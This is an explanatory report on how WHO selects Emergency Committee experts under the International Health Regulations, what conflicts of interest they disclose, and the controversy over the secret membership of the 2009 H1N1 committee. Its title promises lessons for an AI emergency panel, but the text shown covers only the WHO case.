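# How the WHO Emergency Committee's experts are chosen, what they disclose, and what this means for an AI emergency panel

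## What is the WHO Emergency Committee, and who chooses its members?

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for public health. When a disease threatens to cross borders, WHO and its member states act under the International Health Regulations (IHR), a binding agreement in force since 2007. WHO's *Emergencies* (2019), a public Q&A page, lists 196 countries as parties. Under the IHR, only the Director-General, who heads WHO, can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The Director-General normally consults an Emergency Committee first, a group of outside experts convened for that one event.

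WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the text of the rules that, according to WHO, has been current since 19 September 2025. It defines a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as "an extraordinary event" that poses a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. A pandemic emergency is a higher grade of PHEIC, caused by a communicable disease that, among other conditions, is overwhelming health systems in several states or is at high risk of doing so.

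A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which are non-binding advice to states on matters such as screening travellers. These recommendations expire after three months, so the committee must meet at least that often while the emergency lasts.

### The committee advises and the Director-General decides

Article 48 of the IHR limits the committee to three questions: whether an event is a PHEIC, whether a PHEIC has ended, and what the temporary recommendations should be. The committee forwards its views to the Director-General, who makes "the final determination" under Article 49. According to WHO, the Director-General also considers information from the affected states and other scientists, as well as the risks of harm to health, international spread and disruption to travel.

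The Director-General's decision often follows the committee's advice so closely that the two look like one act. The legal scholar Villarreal (2022) describes how the committee on the new coronavirus agreed on 30 January 2020 that the outbreak should be declared a PHEIC, and the Director-General followed that advice. WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024* records both the committee's first meeting and the declaration on 14 August 2024.

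During the Ebola epidemic of 2026, the Director-General declared a PHEIC before consulting an Emergency Committee. He made the declaration on 17 May, over an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, after consulting the two governments. In remarks that WHO (2026) published three days later, he said this was the first time a PHEIC had been declared in that order. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. Its approval is evidently not a legal condition for declaring an emergency. Its influence comes from the trust that the Director-General and governments place in its judgement, which is why its membership matters so much.

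### From the roster to the meeting

Selection starts long before any outbreak, with a standing list called the IHR Expert Roster. Under Article 47, the Director-General keeps this list of people in all relevant fields, such as virology, vaccine development and infectious disease epidemiology. The Director-General can appoint someone for their qualifications or experience, after consulting the authorities of the expert's country. WHO's *IHR Expert Roster* explains that the Director-General also appoints one member at the request of each state that is party to the IHR. There are 196 parties, so this rule alone could put 196 government choices on the roster. Intergovernmental organisations and regional economic blocs may propose names too, though the Director-General appoints these only "where appropriate".

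On most other matters, the roster and the committee follow WHO's general regulations on expert panels, published in *Basic Documents*, the volume of WHO's governing texts. An appointment lasts at most four years. The Director-General may renew it, or end it early if WHO's interests require, and must report any early ending to the Executive Board, one of WHO's governing bodies.

When an event arises, the Director-General picks the committee from the roster and, where appropriate, from WHO's other expert panels. Article 48 sets two criteria: the expertise and experience needed for the particular session, and "due regard" to equitable geographical representation. The general regulations add gender balance, a balance between developed and developing countries, and a range of "trends of thought". By WHO's own account, technical ability comes first in practice, and gender balance is "a desirable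 aim". Neither set of rules fixes the committee's size. The Director-General decides how many experts to invite and how long they serve, aiming to keep the same people on the same event.

The Director-General does not fully control one place on the committee, because the members should include at least one expert nominated by a state where the event is occurring. The drafters wrote "should" here and "shall" in the surrounding sentences, so a committee without such a member would probably still be valid. The nominee sits as an individual expert. The Director-General must separately invite the government to present its views to the committee, but the government may not seek to postpone the meeting to do so.

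Before each meeting, the Director-General sends the members an agenda, relevant information about the event, and any temporary recommendations he or she proposes. The members elect their own chair. Dimie Ogoina, a professor of medicine in Nigeria, chaired the 2024 mpox committee, and Lucille Blumberg of the University of Pretoria chaired the Ebola committee when it first met in 2026. After each meeting, the committee prepares a brief report on its proceedings and deliberations.

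### Members and advisers

Committee members must come from the roster or another WHO panel. The Director-General may also appoint technical experts from anywhere to advise the committee, with or without a request from it. This lets the committee hear from the person who knows most about a new threat, even if that person isn't on the roster or a WHO panel.

Under WHO's guidelines on declarations of interests for its experts, the main difference between members and temporary advisers is that only members take part in a meeting's decisions. Temporary advisers supply papers or advice and join the discussion. Under WHO's internal manual for expert committees, they are part of the meeting's secretariat and cannot stand for chair. WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*, the membership page for the 2009 influenza pandemic, accordingly lists Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London as an adviser, under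 a separate heading below the members.

The difference between members and advisers may be smaller than it looks. Under the rules of procedure in WHO's general regulations, expert committees do not vote on scientific questions. Members who cannot agree may have their own opinions recorded in the report, with reasons. When a group works towards a common view through discussion, a persuasive adviser could influence the result about as much as a member does. WHO asks advisers for the same declaration of interests as members, which seems right given that they could have similar influence.

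### One official at both ends

Under these rules, the same official chooses the advisers and receives their advice. The Director-General appoints people to the roster, selects from it for each event, convenes the meeting, supplies the information, drafts the recommendations on which the committee comments, and makes the final decision. Under the general regulations, the Director-General is also automatically the secretary of every expert committee, usually acting through a delegate, and authorises the publication of its reports.

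An official who wanted a particular answer could therefore choose people likely to give it. The Director-General can declare an emergency without the committee's support, so a hand-picked committee would add no legal authority, but it would make the declaration appear to have independent support. That appearance matters a good deal when governments decide how seriously to take a declaration and how much to spend in response.

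There are some checks. States fill part of the roster, the committee elects its chair, and dissenting members can record their disagreement. Under the general regulations, nobody may alter a committee's report without its consent. However, the Director-General can alert the chair to a statement that might harm WHO or a member state, and the chair may then delete it without telling the other members. Apart from the affected state's nominee, none of these checks affects which members are chosen for a given event.

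### What members promise

Members serve unpaid, and WHO covers only their travel and a daily allowance during meetings. They don't depend on WHO for income, but nearly all of them must earn a living elsewhere, at a university, a government institute or a company. Many of the ties that later cause problems come from those jobs.

Members also promise to be independent. Under the general regulations, they act as "international experts serving the Organization exclusively" and may not seek or accept instructions from any government or other outside authority. The code of conduct that WHO sends with the declaration form extends this to employers, and experts undertake to give their personal views with WHO's best interest in mind. So the head of a state laboratory, put forward by her own health ministry, promises to give her own view rather than the ministry's. Outsiders have no good way of checking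 whether she does. WHO relies on the promise and on reminders, including one that staff following its manual write into the welcome speech.

The code also binds experts to confidentiality. They may not speak publicly about the committee's work or their own advice without WHO's prior consent. Temporary advisers sign a confidentiality undertaking that continues after their assignment ends.

A declaration of interests is an expert's written statement to WHO of relevant financial, professional and other ties. WHO's guidelines cover consulting fees, shares, patents and company money for research, including money that goes to the expert's university rather than to the expert. They also cover the interests of a spouse or partner and of children, and in some cases those of an employer or close colleagues. The guidelines cover the four years before the work in question. Experts complete the form before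 joining the roster and again when WHO asks them to a particular meeting, and staff must assess it before sending a formal invitation. There can be very little time for the second check. In May 2026, the committee first met only two days after the Ebola emergency was declared.

A conflict of interest is an interest that could affect an expert's objectivity, or that people could reasonably see as affecting it. A virologist whose laboratory depends on grants from a vaccine maker has a conflict when the committee discusses vaccines, even if her advice is correct and unbiased. WHO also counts cases where an expert would gain an unfair commercial advantage from what she learns at the meeting. Strong opinions alone usually do not qualify, because WHO invites experts for their opinions, but leading an organisation that has publicly and repeatedly taken a fixed position on the issue can.

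Recusal is the withdrawal of a conflicted expert from all or part of a discussion or decision. A "yes" on the form does not automatically lead to recusal. A WHO officer first judges whether the interest is significant. If it may be, staff assess whether the expert can take part at all, or only under certain conditions. WHO's *Members and Advisers*, a page on another of its expert groups, uses the phrase "partial or total exclusion", which makes it clearer that WHO decides, not the expert. Anyone who refuses to fill in the form cannot take part.

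All of this relies on what experts report about themselves. WHO's definition of a conflict covers an interest "declared by an expert". Staff compare the form with the expert's CV, but a tie that appears in neither document could easily go unnoticed.

### Four things that can be secret

People who call a committee secret may mean that it hides its members' names, their interests, its deliberations or its evidence. A committee could name every member without disclosing their interests, or meet in private and still release all the data it used.

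WHO now posts the names and job titles of committee members and advisers on its website, though it withheld them during the 2009 pandemic. Article 49 requires the Director-General to tell all states who sat on the committee and what views it gave, and afterwards to make this information public.

Members' interests are disclosed less widely. WHO staff see the whole declaration. Fellow members hear about declared interests at the start of the meeting, including those too small to justify exclusion. The public sees only what WHO judges to be a potential conflict. Article 49 of the IHR does not require interests to be published, so publication depends on WHO's own policy, which a Director-General could presumably narrow without asking states to amend the IHR.

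The committee deliberates in private unless it expressly decides otherwise and the Director-General fully agrees. Outsiders get the report, which can be blunt. In WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the members called the growth of the Ebola epidemic a matter of "grave concern" and raised the possibility of "an operational reset" of the response. But the general regulations don't allow signed contributions in such reports, so readers may learn that members disagreed but not who took which side.

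The Director-General must send states the evidence supporting temporary recommendations and later make it public. As drafted, Article 49 has no equally explicit duty for the declaration itself. WHO can still publish its grounds for a declaration, and WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives them in detail, including the 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths then reported in Ituri Province. Other material may never be published. WHO says that the information before its advisory bodies is confidential in most cases, and that some of it is proprietary to WHO or its partners.

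## Who sat on the 2009 committee, and what ties did they have?

The first Emergency Committee under the IHR held its first meeting on 25 April 2009, when a new influenza virus, H1N1, was spreading in Mexico and the United States. The Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared a PHEIC the same day. Most of what outsiders know about how WHO assembled the committee comes from the Review Committee led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine. The Review Committee's report on the pandemic appears in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011).

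### How WHO put the committee together

WHO sought experts in influenza and other acute respiratory illness, virology, epidemiology, modelling and laboratory practice. It also wanted expertise in vaccines, antiviral drugs, drug resistance and infection control, and in airports, ports, aviation and shipping. It probably included the transport fields because the IHR aim to control disease without needless interference with travel and trade, as WHO's *Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 briefing note 19* (2009) explained.

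Most of the members worked for governments or universities, and none worked for a drug company. Nancy Cox ran the influenza division of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Masato Tashiro ran the department of viral diseases and vaccine control at Japan's National Institute of Infectious Diseases. Rogelio Pérez Padilla headed Mexico's national institute for respiratory diseases. The chair, John Mackenzie, was a professor of tropical infectious diseases at Curtin University in Australia. The committee also included André Basse, a diplomat at Senegal's embassy in Paris, and Anthony Evans, an official of the International Civil Aviation Organization.

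The Review Committee later concluded that a broader range of expertise, including risk communication, might have been useful. Its list of skills for an influenza committee also included veterinary science and systematic review, which means collecting and weighing all the studies on a question.

WHO invited Mexico and the United States, where the outbreak began, to take part. At the first meeting, their representatives reported that the virus was genetically unlike other influenza viruses and was spreading between people easily enough to cause outbreaks. More states joined the meeting on declaring a pandemic. According to WHO, as quoted in *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), that meeting included representatives of Australia, Canada, Chile, Japan, Mexico, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. All eight had widespread outbreaks, and WHO wanted to hear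 any reservations from the countries likely to suffer economic and social harm first.

### Nine rounds of advice

The committee met nine times between April 2009 and August 2010, eight times by teleconference and once by email. After the affected states and WHO staff briefed the committee, Mackenzie called on members to speak, usually in alphabetical order, and they reached their views by consensus. He told the Review Committee that the Emergency Committee "did not exist outside meetings". It could not call its own meetings or offer unsolicited advice.

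At the first meeting, members agreed that a PHEIC was occurring but wanted more information before WHO raised its influenza alert from Phase 3 to Phase 4. The alert scale was separate from the PHEIC, and its highest level, Phase 6, meant a pandemic. WHO moved to Phase 4 on 27 April, Phase 5 on 29 April and Phase 6 on 11 June 2009.

Accounts differ on how much say the members had in the move to Phase 5. Chan had planned to convene the full committee, but instead held a call with only the chair, the vice-chair and the rapporteur. According to a timeline in Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee examines undue influence, coordination in WHO avian flu response* (2010), the full committee then agreed electronically. The Review Committee criticised Chan for conferring with a subset of members rather than inviting input from all. Both accounts could be true if the other members approved the move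 by email without a chance to discuss it.

The Review Committee counted four full meetings before Phase 6 and gave dates for four more, in September and November 2009 and in February and June 2010, for a total of eight. The ninth was presumably the consultation on ending the PHEIC, which Chan declared over on 10 August 2010.

### Fourteen, fifteen or sixteen members

WHO published the members' names on the day it ended the emergency. Until then it had named only Mackenzie, saying that secrecy protected the experts from outside pressure. Sources disagree on how many members there were, even though the names are public.

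The original list survives in a copy, *WHO releases names of experts and advisor to the Emergency Committee*, posted by Knowledge Ecology International, an advocacy group that campaigns on access to medicines. It contains 15 members and one adviser, Neil Ferguson, and the Review Committee gave the same count. The BMJ, the British medical journal that published Cohen and Carter's article, referred to 16 members, which is correct if the adviser is counted as a member.

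WHO's current page lists only fourteen members and Ferguson. It omits Wing Hong Seto, a microbiologist at Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong. WHO gives no reason, and the omission may be a copying error, as the same page misspells Evans's surname.

The committee nevertheless had fourteen members at any single meeting. Lawson Ahadzie, formerly of Ghana's health service, left after the fifth meeting because he had joined WHO's staff. Muhammad Akbar Chaudhry, a professor of medicine in Lahore, joined at the sixth. The Review Committee dates that meeting to November 2009, so Chaudhry had no part in the advice on declaring a pandemic.

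### What the six experts declared

WHO published the names along with summaries of interests for five members and Ferguson. The other ten members had declared nothing relevant. In the table, GSK is the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, and IFPMA is the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations, the drug industry's trade body.

| Expert | Kind of tie | Companies or bodies | Sum published |
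|---|---|---|---|
| Nancy Cox, CDC | Funding of her unit, for vaccine research and virus isolation | IFPMA | None |
| Arnold Monto, University of Michigan | Personal consultancies, current and past | GSK, Novartis, Roche, Baxter, Sanofi | Under $10,000 for each consultancy |
| Arnold Monto | Grant to his research unit for a trial comparing two kinds of influenza vaccine, 2007–2008 | Sanofi Pasteur | None |
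| Claude Thibeault, aviation medicine consultant, Montreal | Medical adviser to a trade body since 2004 | International Air Transport Association | None |
| John Wood, UK National Institute for Biological Standards and Control | Contract research by his unit on influenza vaccines | Sanofi Pasteur, CSL, IFPMA, Novartis, Powdermed | None |
| Maria Zambon, UK Health Protection Agency | Funding of her centre for contract work in her laboratory | Sanofi, Novartis, CSL, Baxter, GSK | None |
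| Neil Ferguson (adviser), Imperial College London | Personal consultancies, ending in 2007 | Roche, Novartis, GSK Biologicals | Under $7,000 in total in 2007 |

Only Monto and Ferguson declared personal fees from drug companies. For Monto, WHO gave a ceiling for each consultancy but no total. If he had one consultancy with each of the five companies, his fees could have totalled up to about $50,000. WHO also did not say which consultancies were still running in 2009, which is probably the most useful detail it could have given.

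Ferguson's ties were older. He told the trade journalist Sukkar (2010), in *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma*, that he had stopped consulting for drug companies two years before the pandemic, partly because he wanted to advise public bodies. He had sat on scientific advisory boards for Roche and GSK and spoken at a symposium sponsored by Roche. The companies were interested in research he had already published on how antivirals and vaccines might affect a pandemic. WHO's original summary named only these two companies, and WHO added Novartis after Ferguson supplied more information. The Novartis tie was small and had ended years before, but it is an example of what self-reporting can miss.

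Cox, Wood and Zambon declared money that went to their institutions. Wood's institute was part of the Health Protection Agency, so Wood and Zambon, two of the fifteen members, had the same parent employer. The agency told Sukkar that neither scientist had received "any personal financial gain" from its work with drug companies. That statement addresses the suspicion that they were enriching themselves, but not the concern about laboratories that depend on company money. WHO did not publish the value of these contracts, so readers could not tell how much of a laboratory's work the companies paid for.

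Thibeault's tie was to airlines, which stood to lose money if governments restricted travel. On 27 April 2009, on the committee's advice, Chan recommended that countries not close their borders or restrict international travel, and this recommendation stood until the emergency ended. Ferguson told Sukkar that the committee never advised WHO on antivirals or vaccines. If so, the airline tie was more directly relevant to the committee's recommendations than any of the drug-company ties, although critics gave it little attention. There is no sign that Thibeault steered the travel advice. WHO had wanted someone who understood aviation, and Thibeault, as an adviser to the airlines' trade body, was an obvious candidate.

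WHO judged that none of these interests warranted excluding anyone, fully or partially. It told the rest of the committee about them, and its spokesman Gregory Hartl said no other member had objected. Hartl also described declaration as "an honour-based system". WHO did not explain what would have been serious enough to exclude someone. Tony Delamothe, the BMJ's deputy editor, asked for that explanation after the list came out. WHO's *Strengthening response to pandemics and other public-health emergencies* (2011), the published edition of the Review Committee's report, found that WHO had not managed the members' potential conflicts in a timely way.

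Press reports and official documents both use the number five, but for different groups. The Review Committee wrote that five members, including Thibeault, and an adviser had declared potential conflicts. Sukkar wrote that five of the 16 had ties to the drug industry, a count that includes Ferguson but not Thibeault. Of the fifteen full members, four had drug-industry ties of some kind, and one of them, Monto, had declared personal fees.

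Judging by job titles, Cox, Monto, Tashiro, Wood and Zambon were the members who specialised in influenza viruses or vaccines. Of these five, only Tashiro declared no ties. Most members without ties worked in related fields such as infection control, disease surveillance and general medicine. Removing everyone with a drug-industry tie would have left a reasonably large committee with little specialist knowledge of the virus.

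### The BMJ investigation

Two months before WHO published the list, Deborah Cohen, the BMJ's features editor, and Philip Carter of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, tried to work out who was on it. They had a copy of the IHR Expert Roster, a list of about 160 people. They picked out roughly 15 with influenza expertise and emailed them to ask whether they sat on the committee. Members could not confirm that they did because they had signed confidentiality agreements.

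The journalists nevertheless confirmed three members: Monto, Wood and Tashiro. Monto did not answer directly, but a biography from the Infectious Diseases Society of America described him as a member. Five other experts said they were not on the committee. Zambon replied only that she undertook "various advisory roles to WHO" and completed declarations of interest before doing so. WHO's list in August included all three confirmed members and Zambon.

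Cohen and Carter took their evidence of ties from competing-interest statements in medical journals, Roche's marketing material and payment figures that GSK had published in the United States. According to the GSK figures, the company paid Monto $3,000 in speaker fees between the second and last quarters of 2009. The committee was advising WHO for most of that time. Cohen and Carter did not date the talks, so Monto may have given them before or after WHO declared Phase 6. WHO's later summary lists consultancies for GSK but not speaker fees, perhaps because WHO counted the two together.

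The other two identified members denied any personal conflict of interest. Tashiro said that, as a Japanese government official, he could have no such interests in private companies. Wood said his institute must work closely with manufacturers because it has a statutory duty to set measurement standards for biological medicines and to test their safety and efficacy.

Cohen and Carter also reported that the Emergency Committee's chair sat on the Review Committee, the panel examining WHO's response to the pandemic, and that 13 of the panel's 29 members were also on the IHR roster. Mackenzie and Evans, both members of the Emergency Committee, resigned from the Review Committee before it finished. They had a conflict of interest that didn't involve company money, because they would have been judging advice they had helped to give.

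### The authors of the 2004 guidance

Much of the BMJ article was about earlier events that involved mostly different people. In October 2002, WHO brought influenza experts together in Geneva to prepare guidelines on using vaccines and antivirals in a pandemic. Representatives of Roche and the vaccine maker Aventis Pasteur attended. WHO published the guidelines in 2004, with annexes by three named scientists. Cohen and Carter found that all three had received money from drug companies and that WHO had mentioned none of it.

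Fred Hayden of the University of Virginia wrote the annex on antivirals. It advised countries considering these drugs to stockpile them in advance, because supplies were very limited. Hayden confirmed that Roche, which made the antiviral oseltamivir (Tamiflu), was paying him for lectures and consultancy when WHO produced and published the guidance. GSK, which made the rival drug zanamivir (Relenza), had paid him for similar work until 2002.

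Monto wrote the annex on vaccines. In journal articles between 2000 and 2004, he had declared fees and research support from Roche and GSK, and research funding from ViroPharma. Karl Nicholson of the University of Leicester wrote a general annex on pandemic influenza. He had declared travel sponsorship and honoraria from GSK and Roche, and consultancy fees from three other companies, though he said his financial relations with Roche had ended in 2001.

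Only Monto appears in the accounts of both WHO's pandemic preparations and the 2009 committee. Hayden and Nicholson did not sit on the committee, so their payments are evidence about how WHO prepared for a pandemic, not about who advised Chan to declare one. Hayden's tie is the most direct in the article, because Roche was paying him when he wrote advice that could increase sales of its drug. This doesn't show that the advice was wrong or that the fees changed it.

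Defenders of the guidance argued that three people could not have controlled it. Michael Osterholm, an influenza expert at the University of Minnesota, noted that WHO had drawn on a panel of 22 scientists and officials. He told Butler, in *Flu experts rebut conflict claims*, that it was "naive" to suggest three people had controlled the guidance. He also said, in a report carried by Medical Xpress (2010), that leaving out the world's top influenza experts would have been a major flaw. The size of the panel is a good reason to doubt that the three authors dictated WHO's overall recommendations, but it is less reassuring about Hayden's annex, which appeared under his name alone.

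### Undisclosed or undeclared

An expert can tell WHO about a tie that WHO then does not make public. An expert who hides a payment from WHO has broken its rules, but one who reports it is not at fault if WHO leaves it out of its publication.

When the BMJ article came out, it was unclear which of these had happened in 2004. The accompanying editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, acknowledged that most of the experts had been open elsewhere about their ties, but noted that WHO would not say how much it had known. Hayden told the journalists that experts had filled out declaration forms for the 2002 meeting. Monto and Nicholson said only that WHO required such forms.

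WHO replied a week later that everyone at the 2002 meeting had been required to submit a form and that it had reviewed all the forms submitted, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO defends pandemic actions, says rules need tightening* (2010). On this account, the experts had told WHO about their ties. WHO said it had not published a summary of these interests with the guidelines and regretted "this oversight". Outsiders still cannot check what the experts wrote, because Chan's office refused to release the forms to Cohen and Carter.

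The authors had declared their interests in journals, but this only partly made up for WHO not disclosing them. Steven Miles, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, argued in CIDRAP News' *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* (2010) that experts' ties should appear everywhere their work does. A health official in Thailand or Nepal who relied on WHO's guidance might have no subscription to those journals. Hayden himself favoured disclosure so that readers could judge whether a tie mattered.

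As far as anyone has shown, the members of the 2009 committee also declared their ties. WHO said in December 2009 that every member had provided a declaration of interests, but the contents did not become public until eight months later.

### Why influenza experts have so many ties

Some industry ties are part of an influenza expert's work. Public laboratories isolate the viruses that companies use to make vaccines, and these laboratories also test the finished products. Companies hold much of the data on their own drugs. Ferguson told Sukkar it would be hard to find a true expert on influenza vaccines and antivirals who had never worked with a drug company. But he thought a scientist with a current financial relationship with a company should probably stay out of policy discussions about its product.

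Other ties have more to do with marketing. Roche's promotional material for oseltamivir featured several leading influenza scientists, and one of the company's marketing goals was to ally itself with "credible third party advocates". Barbara Mintzes, who studies drug promotion at the University of British Columbia, told Cohen and Carter that taking part in marketing was a different kind of conflict from running a company-funded trial. This seems right, because a trial can produce knowledge that an advisory committee needs, whereas a promotional talk mainly lends a scientist's reputation to a product. Mintzes would still keep people with either kind of tie off any committee that writes guidelines, and consult them separately.

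Industry money can also reach advisers through a scientific society. WHO prepared its first influenza pandemic plan, in 1999, in collaboration with the European Scientific Working Group on Influenza. Roche and other makers of influenza drugs funded the group entirely, as Cohen and Carter reported, but the plan did not mention this. The group's programme for 2006–2010 included persuading governments to develop a policy for stockpiling antivirals. Its chair, the Dutch virologist Albert Osterhaus, told Butler that there was a "clear firewall" between the group and its funders, and that the group listed them on its website. A declaration form that covers only an expert's own fees and grants could easily miss such a tie, because the company pays the society and the expert may receive nothing.

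## Why did WHO keep the names secret?

WHO always intended to publish the names. When it set up the committee, it debated publishing them at once, but chose to follow its usual practice of naming an expert group's members after they finished their work. Many of these groups finish in a day, but this one took more than fifteen months. By the time WHO published the list in August 2010, the secrecy had become one of the main complaints against it.

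### Protection from pressure

Chan defended the decision in a letter to the BMJ on 8 June 2010, days after the journal published its investigation. *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* (Mara, 2010) reprinted the letter. Chan wrote that WHO had wanted "to protect the experts from commercial or other influences" and that the members had welcomed this. She added that WHO had kept records of every meeting and had made them available to the Review Committee, so on her account secrecy only delayed outside scrutiny.

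Her spokesman, Gregory Hartl, had already told Cohen and Carter in March that protecting the committee from outside influences was a "general principle". In June he told Butler that secrecy protected the committee's deliberations from outside pressure. WHO promised to publish the names and any competing interests once the pandemic was over.

Two days after Chan's letter, WHO gave a more specific reason, CIDRAP News reported. The 2003 epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) had caused considerable economic and social disruption, and WHO concluded that in such a crisis people might lobby or pressure its experts for commercial or political reasons. A country that depends on tourism, for example, has a strong interest in what a committee says about travel.

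Mackenzie, who had worked with WHO during SARS, told the Review Committee that this pressure came from drug companies, companies hoping to sell diagnostic tests, and countries worried about the outbreak and whether they had the right tests. He thought the pressure on a publicly named Emergency Committee could be "enormous" and called anonymity "absolutely essential". He acknowledged that Articles 48 and 49 of the IHR did not mention anonymity, and he wanted WHO to put the rule in writing.

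Mackenzie's experience in 2009 gives the argument less support. He was the only member WHO had named, and he said nobody from the drug industry had approached him (Mara, 2010, *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Pandemic Flu Response*). He meant this as reassurance, since outsiders could not have approached anyone else. But if companies had been eager to lobby the committee, its publicly known chair was the obvious person to start with. This is only one man's experience, and he was talking about the drug industry, not governments.

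### The members were divided

The Review Committee emailed the members to ask about their experience, particularly about anonymity. According to its report, published by WHO, eight of the fifteen members replied, as did the adviser, Neil Ferguson. Of these nine, five said WHO should disclose names and four, including Mackenzie, said it should not.

Supporters of disclosure argued that greater transparency might increase confidence in the committee's recommendations. They also thought that secrecy had damaged WHO's reputation and that this would lead to greater pressure in future. If they were right, a policy meant to protect experts had made things harder for the next group. The Review Committee reported only Mackenzie's reasons against disclosure.

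Some respondents added that if WHO named its experts, it would have to help them with legal matters and the media. This seems a fair request, because members are unpaid and a professor whose name appears in newspapers around the world may have no lawyer or press officer.

Seven members did not answer, so the nine replies are a weak guide to what the whole group thought. Still, the replies are hard to reconcile with Chan's statement that the members had welcomed anonymity. The members may have been content with it in April 2009, when nobody knew how long the work would last, and some may have changed their minds after a year of accusations.

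Two of the experts spoke to *Nature* after their names became public, according to a summary by KFF, a US health policy organisation. Ferguson said he would have been "perfectly happy" for WHO to name him, though he understood why it hadn't. He thought the conspiracy theories showed that scientific committees needed to be transparent. Monto favoured full disclosure where possible. His view carries some weight because he had declared more personal consultancies than anyone else on the list, which gave him more reason than most to prefer secrecy.

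None of the nine respondents had noticed any pressure from third parties. This fits equally well with two explanations: anonymity may have prevented such pressure, or there may have been little to begin with.

### The vaccine group that WHO did name

During the same pandemic, WHO published the names of its standing advisers on vaccines, the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization (SAGE), along with summaries of their interests. SAGE made early recommendations on who should receive the H1N1 vaccine and at what dose. Vaccine makers had at least as much reason to lobby SAGE as to lobby the Emergency Committee, which by Ferguson's account never gave advice on vaccines. Cohen and Carter pointed out that if WHO thinks experts need anonymity to resist outside influence, it must also think that SAGE is exposed to that influence.

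The Emergency Committee's advice went well beyond vaccines to borders and travel, where the SARS experience is most relevant. A defender of WHO could reasonably point this out, but it is mainly a reason to worry about pressure from governments and the travel industry, and the committee already included the medical adviser to the airlines' trade body.

The secrecy also diverted some of the hostility from the Emergency Committee to SAGE. David Salisbury, director of immunisation at England's Department of Health, chaired SAGE during the pandemic. He told Cohen and Carter that people could see who sat on SAGE and so wrongly assumed that it had advised on the pandemic definition and the alert levels. As a result, he said, its members suffered "unfair personal abuse by journalists". This suggests that the Emergency Committee members who asked for help with the media had good reason to.

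Salisbury thought WHO should keep the source of advice confidential where disclosure might put individuals at risk, such as in discussions of bioterrorism, but he did not think pandemic influenza was such a case. This distinction is sensible. A scientist who advises on a deliberate release of smallpox could become a target for the people who released it, while an influenza adviser is more likely to face lobbyists and reporters.

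There are ways to deal with lobbyists other than secrecy. Barbara Mintzes, the researcher on drug promotion, told Cohen and Carter that WHO could guard against undue influence through "strong conflict of interest provisions" and that accountability required making the membership public. WHO could, for example, have named the members and required them to report whenever a company or government approached them during their service.

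In her editorial *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, Fiona Godlee, the BMJ's editor-in-chief, had called for WHO to publish the names and interests. She later told the Review Committee that the degree of anonymity was "unprecedented" and "egregious", according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (2010). "Unprecedented" is probably too strong for the policy itself, since WHO normally withheld names until a group had finished, but it is a fairer description of how long the secrecy lasted.

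### Who could find out anyway

WHO's argument works only if keeping the names from the public also keeps them from the companies and governments that might apply pressure.

Some governments almost certainly knew several of the names. Representatives of the affected states joined some of the meetings, though they may not have stayed for the members' discussion. But the affiliations that WHO lists include government health bodies and an embassy. The CDC, for example, very likely knew that the head of its own influenza division was advising WHO on an influenza pandemic.

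Governments could also apply pressure without knowing any names. In May 2009, at the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, several countries made what Mackenzie called "quite an impassioned plea" for WHO not to move to Phase 6 until there was good evidence of sustained transmission in other countries. Mackenzie told the Review Committee that the Emergency Committee's members had wanted to be "absolutely certain" first, and some of the survey's respondents felt that the announcement came too late. The caution may have been justified on scientific grounds alone, but governments had put their case to WHO in an open political forum, and the committee's chair knew this.

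It is harder to know what companies had found out, but a drug company that had worked with influenza scientists for years could probably have compiled a better list than the BMJ's journalists, who confirmed three members. The confidentiality agreements gave limited protection because they bound only the members. Experts who were not on the committee could say so, and five did, so an influenza specialist on the roster who gave an evasive answer was a likely member. Hartl also told Sukkar that the influenza community was "quite small", which would have made the committee's influenza specialists easy to guess.

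Anonymity also did nothing about existing relationships. At best, it could deter a company from approaching someone because she was on the committee. A company that already employed a member as a consultant did not need to find her, and the secrecy kept outsiders from asking whether the relationship mattered.

The policy most reliably kept the names from journalists, independent scientists and the public. This spared members some unpleasant press attention, but it also hid at least one real conflict of interest. Because WHO had named Mackenzie, Cohen and Carter could point out that he also sat on the Review Committee, but they did not mention that Anthony Evans did too. When Mackenzie and Evans resigned from the review, WHO did not specify Evans's role in its pandemic response, according to CIDRAP News' *Two who helped WHO's pandemic response quit review panel*. The public could not see his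 conflict until the list came out in August.

### Publication in August 2010

WHO put the list online on 10 August 2010. *WHO Declares Flu Pandemic Over; Experts Behind Response Revealed* (Mara, 2010) noted that eight of the fifteen members came from developed countries and the rest from larger developing ones. The press focused more on the members' declarations of interests, and the reports KFF collected from Agence France-Presse and the *Toronto Sun* concentrated on links to drug companies.

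Critics welcomed the publication but were not satisfied. Tony Delamothe of the BMJ told Sukkar that the journal was still not convinced that WHO had needed to wait until the pandemic ended. Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament, had led an inquiry into the H1N1 response for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), a body of national parliamentarians separate from the European Union. In a PACE statement (2010), he said that the experts "got it wrong" and that their advice had led governments to waste large sums of money.

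WHO published the list in August 2010, when many people had already made up their minds about the pandemic, and those views shaped how they read it. If WHO had published it in April 2009, readers would have learned about the members' ties before anyone knew how severe the pandemic would be. Anyone who objected to a member could have asked WHO to exclude that person from some or all of the discussions. By the time the list came out, the committee had disbanded, so objections could no longer change who took part.

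### The Review Committee's verdict

The Review Committee concluded that WHO should have disclosed the names from the start. It considered keeping them secret an understandable attempt to protect the members, but found that the secrecy had "paradoxically fed suspicions" that WHO had something to hide.

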